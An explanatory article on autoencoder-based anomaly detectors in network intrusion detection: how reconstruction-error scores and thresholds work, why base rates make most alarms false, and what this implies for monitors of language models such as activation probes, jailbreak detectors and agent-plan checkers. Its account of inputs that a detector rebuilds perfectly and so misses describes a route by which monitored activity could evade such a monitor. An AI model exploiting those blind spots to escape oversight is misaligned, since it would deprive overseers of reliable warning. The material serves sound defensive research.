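# Reconstruction-error anomaly detectors as monitors for AI systems: what false alarms in network intrusion detection imply

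## What is a reconstruction-error detector?

A reconstruction-error detector is a program that finds unusual data by trying to rebuild it. A neural network compresses each input and then rebuilds it from the compressed form. Developers train the network only on ordinary data, so it becomes good at rebuilding such data, and they expect it to rebuild anything else badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version is used as an anomaly score, a number that grows as an input departs from the data the developers took as normal. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen limit.

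Network security researchers have built reconstruction-error detectors for years. Others now propose similar detectors for large language models, hoping to flag unsafe outputs or odd internal activity without first collecting examples of every kind of harm.

### Known patterns and unusual traffic

Network intrusion detection means monitoring the traffic on a computer network for signs of attack. The simplest method is to compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that match known threats. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of malware that arrives as an e-mail attachment called freepics.exe (Scarfone and Mell, 2007). A signature for that filename catches the malware until the attacker renames the file, for instance to freepics2.exe.

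Anomaly detection starts from normal activity instead. The operator records what a network usually does (for example, Web traffic takes up 13% of bandwidth in working hours), and the detector flags large departures from that record. This appeals to people worried about unknown attacks because it can flag malware that has no signature yet, such as when an infected machine suddenly sends masses of e-mail. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, a survey from July 2026, still draws much the same distinction and adds that false alarms may increase when harmless behaviour changes over time.

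Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), who introduced *Kitsune*, a detector built from many small autoencoders, object to training a classifier on labelled attacks because labelling takes expert time and normal traffic differs from one network to the next. More fundamentally, they argue, a classifier recognises only the classes in its training data, and nobody can collect every class of malicious traffic in advance. Models trained only on harmless traffic don't need examples of attacks, and *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) says they can "theoretically" identify zero-day attacks, the ones defenders have never seen.

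The theory equates unusual activity with hostile activity, which can produce both false alarms and missed attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, defines anomaly detection more modestly, as treating whatever is unusual for a user or computer as suspect and worth further investigation. Under this definition, an alarm is a reason to investigate, so the detector needs somebody to follow up its alarms.

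### How an autoencoder produces a score

The detector needs numbers as input. In *A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Fernández and Xu (2019) gave their network 72 numbers for each network flow. A flow groups the packets that pass between two addresses and ports under one protocol, and is described by statistics such as its duration, packet count and byte count. Fernández and Xu rescaled the continuous statistics to run from 0 to 1, which keeps features with large values, such as byte counts, from dominating the rest.

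An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder compresses the input, and its decoder rebuilds it. Without some constraint, the network could copy any input, rebuilding attacks as accurately as harmless traffic. The usual constraint is a bottleneck, a middle layer with fewer neurons than there are input numbers. Fernández and Xu's bottleneck had 16 neurons for 72 inputs. The network can recover 72 numbers from 16 only if the 72 are related in regular ways. For instance, a flow with more packets usually carries more bytes, so one stored number can capture much of the information in both. Training on harmless flows fits the network to their regularities. When an attack breaks one of these regularities, the decoder rebuilds the flow as if it still held, so the output does not match the input.

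The reconstruction error measures that mismatch. Mirsky and colleagues use the root-mean-square error. For an input $x$ with $n$ numbers and a rebuilt version $\hat{x}$, it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}(x,\hat{x})=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}$$

In words: take the difference for each number, square it, average the squares and take the root.

Suppose a detector takes two inputs, the megabytes a machine sends and the megabytes it receives each minute. In normal use, both stay near 10 and rise and fall together. The encoder keeps only their mean, and the decoder uses that mean as its reconstruction of both inputs. With two inputs, the error formula simplifies to half the gap between them. The detector raises an alarm when this error exceeds 2.

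| Event | Sent, received | Rebuilt as | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | (10, 11) | (10.5, 10.5) | 0.5 | No alarm, correctly |
| Attack: a flood of requests, few answered | (10, 2) | (6, 6) | 4 | Hit |
| New but harmless backup | (50, 10) | (30, 30) | 20 | False alarm |
| Attack: a hijacked machine relaying traffic | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | 0 | Miss |

The backup scores five times as high as the attack that the detector catches, so any threshold high enough to let the backup through also lets the attack through. In the NIST guide, Scarfone and Mell describe a similar case, in which a maintenance job moves large files once a month. The job may never run during the detector's training, and then it sets off an alarm when it first runs afterward.

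The miss at (30, 30) is more surprising, because the machine is handling three times its usual traffic. The error measures how far a point lies from the line on which sent equals received, not how far it lies from the training data, so points on the line have zero error however far they are from that data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove more generally that, at any distance from the normal data, there are points that a linear autoencoder rebuilds perfectly. They show the same for a simple non-linear network on data with exactly this geometry, and find similar behaviour in experiments with more complex data. The proof does not show how often real attacks land on such points, but some evidently land close enough to be hard to detect. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* reports that certain attacks often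 have low reconstruction errors, so catching them means accepting many false alarms.

An obvious fix is to check the compressed number as well. A mean of 30 is unusual on a machine that normally averages about 10, so this check would catch the relay. It would also flag the backup a second time, because the backup's mean is 30 too. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances in the compressed space do not always work as a safeguard.

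Another repair is to add backups to the training data and widen the bottleneck to two numbers so that the network can represent them. In the toy example, however, two stored numbers are enough to copy any pair, so every error can fall to zero, leaving the detector nothing to flag. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off geometrically. A network with too much freedom rebuilds anomalies along with normal data and misses them, while one with too little discards legitimate variation and raises false alarms. The paper illustrates the first failure with images of handwritten digits, where 4, 5 and 7 count as normal. The network distorts an 8 badly, which marks it as an anomaly. But it can reproduce a 1 nearly intact, although it never saw one in training, because a 1 lies close to the range of shapes that the three normal digits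 span.

Their remedy is to distort normal examples during training and penalise the network for reproducing the distortions. This improved detection on standard benchmarks, though its guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the distortions sample. It could not fix the toy detector, because the attack at (10, 2) and the backup at (50, 10) have the same five-to-one ratio, and a network that had learned to accept backups of every size would also accept the attack. The detector would need another feature, such as where the data is going, to tell them apart.

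### Counting hits and false alarms

The threshold is the anomaly score above which the detector raises an alarm. Once an operator sets it, every event falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented for a detector that has scored 10,000 connections.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

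The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm, which in this table is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, also 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that were raised by harmful events, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. Axelsson calls precision the Bayesian detection rate.

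People easily confuse precision with the detection rate. Precision divides the 90 detected attacks by the total number of alarms, whereas the detection rate divides them by the total number of attacks. This detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, yet more than half of its alarms are false. Precision falls further as attacks become rarer, which is why Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do.

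Moving the threshold trades missed detections against false alarms. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100% if the detector flags every event, and both 0% if it flags none. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

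The table contains 990,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless event. In 882,090 of them, only the harmful event is above the threshold, so it has the higher score. The harmless event scores higher in 990 pairs for the same reason. The order of the remaining pairs depends on the exact scores, which puts the AUROC between 0.891 and 0.999. For the four toy events, only one of the four pairs is in the right order, giving an AUROC of 0.25. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on how many harmful and harmless events there are, a detector can have an excellent AUROC and poor precision.

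### What such a detector could monitor in a language model

A language model receives text, computes on it and produces more text. A reconstruction-error detector could work on the text or on the numbers the model computes between input and output.

The standard way to detect anomalies in text is to have a language model turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and then score the embedding with an anomaly detector. Xiao and Fan (2025) tested this method in *Text-ADBench* and found that the results depended largely on the quality of the embedding. Deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple ones, such as one that measures the distance to the nearest normal examples. This fits the toy example, where the two features were as much at fault as the network.

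*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) applies an autoencoder to the written plans of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The network learns to rebuild valid sequences of steps and to match a plan to its task. One anomaly in the test data is a plan for a telecom customer, with steps such as checking roaming charges and upgrading a phone, plus an inserted search for new applications to download. The extra step is out of place, but the score can't be used to determine whether it is dangerous.

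A language model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). It computes one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. An autoencoder can compress and rebuild these lists just as it does flow statistics. Interpretability researchers also use autoencoders on activations, but mostly to work out what the activations mean rather than to raise alarms. These include sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation with many features, only a few of which are active at once.

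Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, use an autoencoder to detect jailbreaks, which are inputs that attackers craft to get around a model's safety training. At each layer, a small classifier turns the model's activations into an estimate of how unsafe the input is. The autoencoder learns the pattern of these estimates across layers for safe inputs only, and the detector flags any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The method needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it does need labelled safe and unsafe questions to train the classifiers.

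Classifiers of that kind are probes, small models that learn from labelled examples to detect some property from the activations. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens. Developers like probes because the monitored model has already computed its activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Google has deployed probes in Gemini against cyber misuse, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses linear probes to detect harmful content while a model is still writing its answer. Since probes learn from labelled examples of harm, they are closer to signatures than to anomaly detection, although a probe, unlike a filename match, can recognise a request it has never seen.

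A reconstruction-error monitor for a language model would therefore have the same parts as a network monitor: a set of harmless examples, one score and one threshold. Network researchers have long used this design and still report problems with it. *IDSForge* (2026) lists boundaries that are hard to interpret, models that become outdated as traffic changes, and high false-alarm rates. The question is what to expect from language-model monitors given this experience, and where conversations and activations differ enough from network traffic to change that expectation.

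## How do intrusion detectors set the alarm threshold?

Developers usually set the threshold from the scores their detector gives to harmless traffic. They may use the highest of those scores, for instance, or the score that only one harmless event in a hundred exceeds. Each rule depends on a different assumption about future traffic, and two rules applied to the same scores can produce false alarm counts that differ by thousands a day.

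### How Kitsune scores a packet

Mirsky and colleagues designed Kitsune to run on cheap network routers and to score every packet as it arrives. Kitsune describes each packet by the recent traffic around it, because it is hard to tell from a single packet whether it is part of an attack. For example, a request to open a connection may come from an ordinary visitor, or it may be one of millions that an attacker sends to overwhelm a server.

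For each packet, Kitsune computes 23 statistics, including the number of recent packets from the same sender, their average size and how irregular the gaps between them are. Some of these statistics cover everything the sender transmits, and others cover only its traffic with one receiver. Kitsune computes each statistic over five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, for a total of 115 numbers per packet. These numbers can expose an attack that leaves the packets themselves intact. When someone intercepts the video stream from a surveillance camera, for example, the contents may stay legitimate while the delays between packets become more erratic.

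Kitsune keeps running totals (a count, a sum and a sum of squares) because a small router can't store a minute of traffic for every pair of machines. It can calculate an average and a standard deviation from these totals at any moment. Before adding a new packet, it shrinks the old totals according to the time that has passed, so older packets gradually count for less.

During training, Kitsune sorts the 115 inputs into small groups of numbers that rise and fall together. Each group gets its own autoencoder, with a middle layer about three-quarters as wide as the input. A final autoencoder takes the reconstruction errors from all the small autoencoders and learns to rebuild the usual pattern of these errors. Its own reconstruction error is the packet's anomaly score.

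The final autoencoder can detect unusual combinations of errors that a simple sum would hide. For example, if the errors of two small autoencoders normally rise and fall together, it is unusual for one to rise while the other stays low, even if neither error is large. Splitting the work also saves time. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, 35 small autoencoders processed about 5,400 packets a second, compared with about 1,000 for a single large one.

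In most of the tests, Kitsune trained on the first million packets of a recording, which covered 8 to 33 minutes of traffic. It processed each packet once, and its weights stayed fixed after training. The method assumes that the training traffic contains no attacks.

### Common threshold rules

Kitsune's simplest rule uses the largest score from training, $\phi$. The operator multiplies it by a factor $\beta$ of at least 1, and the detector raises an alarm for a packet with score $s$ when

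$$s \ge \beta\phi.$$

Mirsky and colleagues call $\beta$ a sensitivity parameter, although raising it makes the detector less sensitive. If later harmless traffic behaved exactly like the training traffic, about one new packet in a million would score above all of a million training packets. On a link that carries 1,000 packets a second, this would mean about 86 false alarms a day with $\beta$ at 1. A larger $\beta$ puts a margin between the highest training score and the threshold, but no one can tell from the scores of harmless traffic how many attacks will fall within that margin.

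The rule also makes the threshold depend on a single packet. In the published algorithm, the network is still learning while it records its scores, so the highest score may come from an early packet that the network had not yet learned to reconstruct.

As an alternative, Mirsky and colleagues suggest fitting a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to the training scores and raising an alarm when a new score would be very improbable under that curve. This method uses all the training scores instead of only the largest, but the threshold lies far out in the tail, where there are few scores to check the curve against.

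*Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Shahid, Blanc and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold at the mean of the harmless validation scores plus one standard deviation, after discarding any score worse than random guessing would produce. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of harmless events would exceed this threshold. The detector's false-alarm rate was much lower, between 0.1% and 0.5%, and it detected 86.9% to 91.2% of attacks.

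Part of the explanation is probably that the detector combined several autoencoders. Shahid and colleagues trained one for each of four smart-home devices, and the detector raised an alarm only if all four rebuilt the traffic badly. A harmless message from a light bulb that the bulb's own autoencoder rebuilt badly could still pass if the smart plug's autoencoder rebuilt it well. A few large errors may also have inflated the standard deviation and raised the threshold.

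A percentile rule fixes the false-alarm rate directly. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless scores, 1% of those scores lie above it, whatever the shape of their distribution. The rule only assumes that future harmless traffic will resemble the sample. Boone, Seyfi and Afghah (2025), in *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection*, used the 99th percentile in a detector intended for connected vehicles. They also tried lower percentiles on one of their two datasets:

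| Threshold, as a percentile of harmless training scores | False-alarm rate the rule implies | False-alarm rate on new harmless data | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 10% | 21.7% | 98.1% |
| 95th | 5% | 13.2% | 97.8% |
| 99th | 1% | 0.9% | 97.3% |

The two lower thresholds produced more than twice as many false alarms as the rule implies. The 99th percentile produced about the expected number, but the three measured rates are exactly what 23, 14 and 1 false alarms among 106 harmless sequences would give, and one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate. Detection hardly changed across the three thresholds, presumably because most attacks in this dataset scored far above all of them.

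Kukkala, Thiruloga and Pasricha (2020), in *INDRA*, tested the mean, the median, the maximum and several percentiles of the validation errors as thresholds for a detector that monitors messages between a car's control units. The highest thresholds gave high accuracy and few false alarms on their test attacks. Kukkala et al. still chose the 99.9th percentile, slightly below the maximum, because an attacker who changes a signal slowly causes only small errors, which a very high threshold might miss.

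A threshold at the 99.9th percentile implies a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but INDRA's rate reached 2.5% in one attack scenario. This may be partly because Kukkala and colleagues set the threshold from the model's average error but scored each message by its largest signal error, which is never smaller than the average.

Unlike the previous rules, the Youden index requires examples of attacks. It is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the developer picks the threshold that maximizes this difference. Moore (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, used it for autoencoders that monitor control messages in electrical substations. The autoencoders trained only on normal messages, but the validation data used to set the threshold included labelled attacks. A detector built this way still needs the labels that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary, although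 it needs fewer of them.

The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms, even when harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. About 93% of the messages in Moore's test data were normal. The plain autoencoder detected 84% of the attacks, but only 45% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 7.7%. Autoencoders that processed several messages in sequence did much better. The best of them had a similar detection rate, and 89% of its alarms were correct.

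Moore advises operators to recalibrate the threshold on a sample of local normal traffic before deploying such a detector. They could not use the Youden index for this, since normal traffic contains no attacks from which to calculate a detection rate. They would have to use something like a percentile instead.

### The same scores under six rules

Suppose a detector has given these invented scores to 10,000 harmless connections and 100 labelled attacks:

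| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless connections | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,200 | 200 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacks | 2 | 8 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The detector raises an alarm when a score is above the threshold, and the network carries 100,000 harmless connections a day. If future traffic resembles this sample, the rules give the following results:

| Rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Attacks detected |
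|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 2 | 15% | 15,000 | 90% |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 4.1 | 3% | 3,000 | 70% |
| 99th percentile | 8 | 1% | 1,000 | 45% |
| Log-normal curve, top 0.1% | 9.7 | 1% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 99.9th percentile | 16 | 0.1% | 100 | 25% |
| Largest harmless score × 1.5 | 48 | 0% | 0 | 10% |

The log-normal rule is meant to give the same false-alarm rate as the 99.9th percentile, but it produces ten times as many false alarms. The invented scores include more large values than the fitted curve predicts, so the rule sets the threshold too low.

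The last row shows zero false alarms, but a sample of 10,000 harmless connections can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30 false alarms a day.

Only the Youden index used the attack scores to choose its threshold. A developer with no labelled attacks could follow any of the other rules and fill in every column except the last, because harmless data can show how many false alarms to expect from a threshold but not how many attacks it will miss.

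### Missed attacks and daily workload

Fernández and Xu tested their autoencoder on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset in which 19.7% of the network flows are attacks. With the threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.03, the detector raised 89 false alarms, a rate of 0.00013, or about one in 7,700 harmless flows. But it missed 76.7% of the attack flows. Fernández and Xu describe the result as effective in terms of its low false-alarm rate.

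The 76.7% miss rate is a share of attack flows, not of attacks, and it mostly reflects how the detector handled three bulk attacks (two that flood a server and one that scans for open ports), which supply about 93% of the attack flows in the full dataset. An operator could notice a flood of 128,000 flows even if most of them raised no alarm, but would be much less likely to notice Heartbleed, an attack that reads data from a server's memory, because the dataset contains only 11 flows of it.

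Fernández and Xu also trained an ordinary classifier on labelled attacks from the same dataset. Without using network addresses, it detected 96.8% of attack flows at a false-alarm rate of 0.52%. The classifier had an advantage because it had already seen examples of the kinds of attack it had to detect. The comparison still gives some idea of how much detection a developer may lose by training without labels.

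Whether a false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how much traffic the detector scores:

$$\text{false alarms per day} = \text{false-alarm rate} \times \text{harmless events per day}.$$

A link with 1,000 harmless packets a second carries 86.4 million a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, a detector would raise 86,400 false alarms a day, or one every second. Even a small network can reach this volume. Four surveillance cameras, one of each model Mirsky and colleagues used in their tests, would together send more than 1,000 packets a second. To raise only one false alarm an hour at that volume, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.00000028.

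The workload can be much smaller if the detector scores whole flows instead of packets. The smart home that Shahid and colleagues monitored produced 4,027 flows in a week, so their highest false-alarm rate, 0.5%, amounts to about 20 false alarms a week, even though it is five times the rate that produced 86,400 false alarms a day on the packet link. A meaningful comparison of two false-alarm rates therefore requires knowing the alarm unit, which is what one alarm decision covers, and how many units pass in a day.

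### Kitsune against a packet counter

Mirsky and colleagues measured how well Kitsune detects attacks by setting the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 0.001 on the test traffic, instead of using their own threshold rules, and reporting the share of attack packets detected. This is a fair way to measure how well the scores separate attacks from harmless packets, but an operator can't find that threshold in advance because doing so requires knowing which test packets are harmless. They acknowledge this limitation. For one attack, they plot the lowest threshold that avoids false alarms on the training data and the lowest that avoids them during the attack, and treat these as the worst and best cases for threshold selection.

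*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists calibrating thresholds on test data among ten common pitfalls. It reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences and finds at least three of these pitfalls in each.

Another pitfall on their list is comparing a complex method only with other complex methods. Mirsky and colleagues compared Kitsune with four other anomaly detectors and a signature-based system, but the four detectors all used the same 115 features, and nobody had checked whether those features were necessary.

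To check this, Arp and colleagues took one of Kitsune's recordings, in which the Mirai malware infects a security camera on a network of nine smart devices and three PCs. Their detector used only the number of packets in a sliding 10-second window. They set its thresholds with the boxplot method, a textbook way to find outliers. If a quarter of the counts in clean traffic lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above $Q_3$, the normal range runs from

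$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad \text{to} \quad Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

The detector marks a packet as malicious when the count for its window falls outside this range. On the Mirai recording, it beat Kitsune on every measure:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 | Detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Boxplot on packet counts | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

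The main reason is that the recording makes the attack far too easy to detect. Packet frequency changes sharply when the infection begins, 74 minutes in. Harmless traffic seems to stop then too, even though the network has a dozen devices. Arp and colleagues suspect that whoever prepared the data merged separate observations. This helps the boxplot, because it can flag every packet in a window while flagging hardly any harmless ones. In a real network, the infection would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic, and the packet count might barely change.

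Arp and colleagues argue that a good result on the Mirai data can't justify 115 features and 13 autoencoders when a single packet count does better. The result is also poor evidence that the autoencoders learned anything subtler than a change in traffic volume. Arp and colleagues do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai in practice, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. They retested only the Mirai recording, and Mirsky and colleagues had used eight others.

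Arp and colleagues found a similar problem in vulnerability detection. A neural network detected 81.8% of vulnerable source-code snippets at a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. A linear classifier with one-eighteenth as many parameters detected 96.3% at the same rate.

### Settings that change the scores

A threshold becomes unreliable if the scores it divides shift, and those scores depend on the developer's earlier choices. Network researchers ran into this problem before autoencoders became popular, when they used a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements.

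*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) applied PCA to traffic on two backbone networks, which connect cities. The researchers measured each link's traffic in ten-minute intervals. Although each network had more than 40 links, three or four patterns captured the vast majority of the variation, because traffic on different links follows shared rhythms. The method rebuilds each new set of measurements from these patterns and treats the remainder as a possible anomaly. A linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of three or four numbers would do essentially the same. The researchers reported that the method consistently found the largest anomalies and had a very low false-alarm rate.

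In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues ran the original code on a week of traffic from two backbone networks, one of which Lakhina and colleagues had also studied. They varied the settings and checked by hand whether the resulting alarms were false.

When the number of patterns that counted as normal varied within a small range, the false-alarm rate changed by a factor of three or more. Raising or lowering the threshold had a much more predictable effect, so operators could use it to balance false alarms against detections.

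The results also depended on how Ringberg and colleagues grouped the traffic before analysis. Groups that were too large smoothed out all but the most blatant anomalies, while groups that were too small made the detector too sensitive to variations in minor flows. A large anomaly in the data could also distort the model of normal traffic. The best settings differed between the two networks, so operators could not simply copy values that worked elsewhere.

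These findings concern PCA, but an autoencoder's developer makes a similar choice when setting the width of the bottleneck. Kitsune has another such setting, the maximum number of inputs per autoencoder, which affects its speed and detection rate. An operator can move the threshold of a running detector and immediately see how the number of alarms changes. Changing the bottleneck or the grouping of inputs requires retraining the network, which changes every score, so the operator must also choose a new threshold.

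## Why are most intrusion alarms false?

On most networks, attacks are so rare that a detector with a very low false-alarm rate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Axelsson calculated in 1999 how low that rate must be to avoid this. Researchers have since counted alarms at working security teams and asked analysts how they handle them. Many alarms that analysts dismiss as false are technically correct.

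### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and about as many users. Each day the computers write a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. If the site suffers two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, 20 of the million records are affected, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

Whoever answers the alarms needs to know the precision, the probability that an alarm points to an intrusion. Write $I$ for an intrusive record, $\neg I$ for a harmless one and $A$ for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives

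$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}.$$

Here $P(A\mid I)$ is the detection rate and $P(A\mid\neg I)$ is the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of records that are intrusive and raise an alarm, and the denominator is the share of all records that raise an alarm.

If the detector catches every intrusive record and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the precision is

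$$\frac{0.00002\times 1}{0.00002\times 1+0.99998\times 0.00001}\approx 0.67.$$

In a day's records, this means 20 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are still 20 correct alarms but about 1,000 false ones, and precision falls to 2%. The same formula gives the other values in this table:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision at 100% detection | Precision at 70% detection | Precision at 50% detection |
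|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Doubling the detection rate from 50% to 100% at most doubles the precision, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth can raise precision almost tenfold. The reason is easier to see if the theorem is rewritten in terms of odds:

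$$\frac{P(I\mid A)}{P(\neg I\mid A)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)}\times\frac{P(A\mid I)}{P(A\mid\neg I)}.$$

Before any alarm, the odds that a record is intrusive are 1 to 49,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so this ratio has to be about 50,000 before an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong. Halving the false-alarm rate helps as much as doubling the detection rate. But the detection rate can't exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches half of all intrusions can at most double it. Any further improvement has to come from lowering the false-alarm rate.

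Axelsson also counts alarms per event instead of per record. With ten records to an event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive. The base rate is still 2 in 100,000, so the same detection and false-alarm rates give the same precision, with a tenth as many alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day alongside two correct ones. At that point, Axelsson writes, "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". The tenfold reduction requires the false-alarm rate per event to be as low as the rate per record. This may be difficult, since a detector can make a mistake on any of an event's ten records.

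Ignoring the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The autoencoder that Fernández and Xu tested shows how much the base rate can affect precision. It caught 23.3% of attack flows at a false-alarm rate of 0.013%. Almost a fifth of the flows in their test data were attacks, so at these rates 99.8% of alarms would be correct. If attack flows were as rare as intrusive records at Axelsson's site, about 3.5% of alarms would be correct.

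Overall accuracy doesn't show how many alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of Axelsson's records correctly. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) found a similar weakness in scores that weight each class by its size. On a dataset with few attacks, several models scored about 0.97 on weighted F1, which combines precision and detection rate for each class, then averages the classes by size. For attacks alone, their precision was 0.43, so 57% of their alarms were false. On a dataset with nearly equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, the weighted score and the score for attacks were almost the same.

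Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, which was a guess, and ten records per intrusion, a figure from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave on one operating system. Axelsson called the probabilities "subjective", but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact guess. If intrusions were ten times as common, five out of six alarms would still be false at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even with perfect detection. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of all intrusions, and expected the base rate to fall as faster computers wrote more records.

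A much more capable detector doesn't guarantee high precision either. *HIDBench* (2026) tested large language models as intrusion detectors on records of activity inside computers. Their average precision fell from 0.839 on the easier set to 0.237 on the harder one in one pair of datasets, and from 0.781 to 0.071 in another.

### Alarms at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained 115.6 million alarms raised between April 2018 and July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. All the alarms came from Zeek, a network monitoring tool, and from rules that the centre's security team maintains.

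The nine-member team received an average of about 134,000 alarms a day until August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, when its rules were better tuned. By then the centre also had a system that could automatically block suspicious addresses. This system dealt with 45% of the alarms, leaving almost 14,000 a day.

For the later period, Yang and colleagues worked with two of the centre's analysts to identify what had caused the alarms:

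| Cause | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alarm raised by activity that matches the alarm's pattern but is harmless, such as a security scan that the centre ordered. The researchers put an alarm in this category only when they had clear evidence, so the 48.9% share is a minimum. The share of failed attempts is also a minimum, because the unknown alarms may include more of them. The unknown alarms may also include successful attacks that the team missed.

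About one alarm in 13,000 came from a successful attack. This figure depends heavily on one attack, which set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alarms from successful attacks. Two other attacks set off the remaining 13.

The 0.01% is a precision (the share of alarms that were true), not a base rate. The dataset leaves out harmless events that raised no alarm, so we can't use it to calculate a false-alarm rate or to check Axelsson's assumptions directly. But it does show that a working security team's alarms can have a precision far below the 2% at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring about them.

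In the attack that raised 1,101 alarms, the attacker got into a database server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, through a user account that had no password. This raised no alarm. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan other machines. The first alarm came when the server contacted 250 of them within five seconds. Most of the alarms that followed were for attempts to log in to other computers. An analyst cut off the server at 7:11. That day, the team also received 16,738 alarms unrelated to the attack.

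The same attacker had scanned the centre's machines on five days during the previous month, raising one alarm each time. Those five alarms were correct and early, but nothing distinguished them from the millions of other alarms for scans that did not lead to an intrusion.

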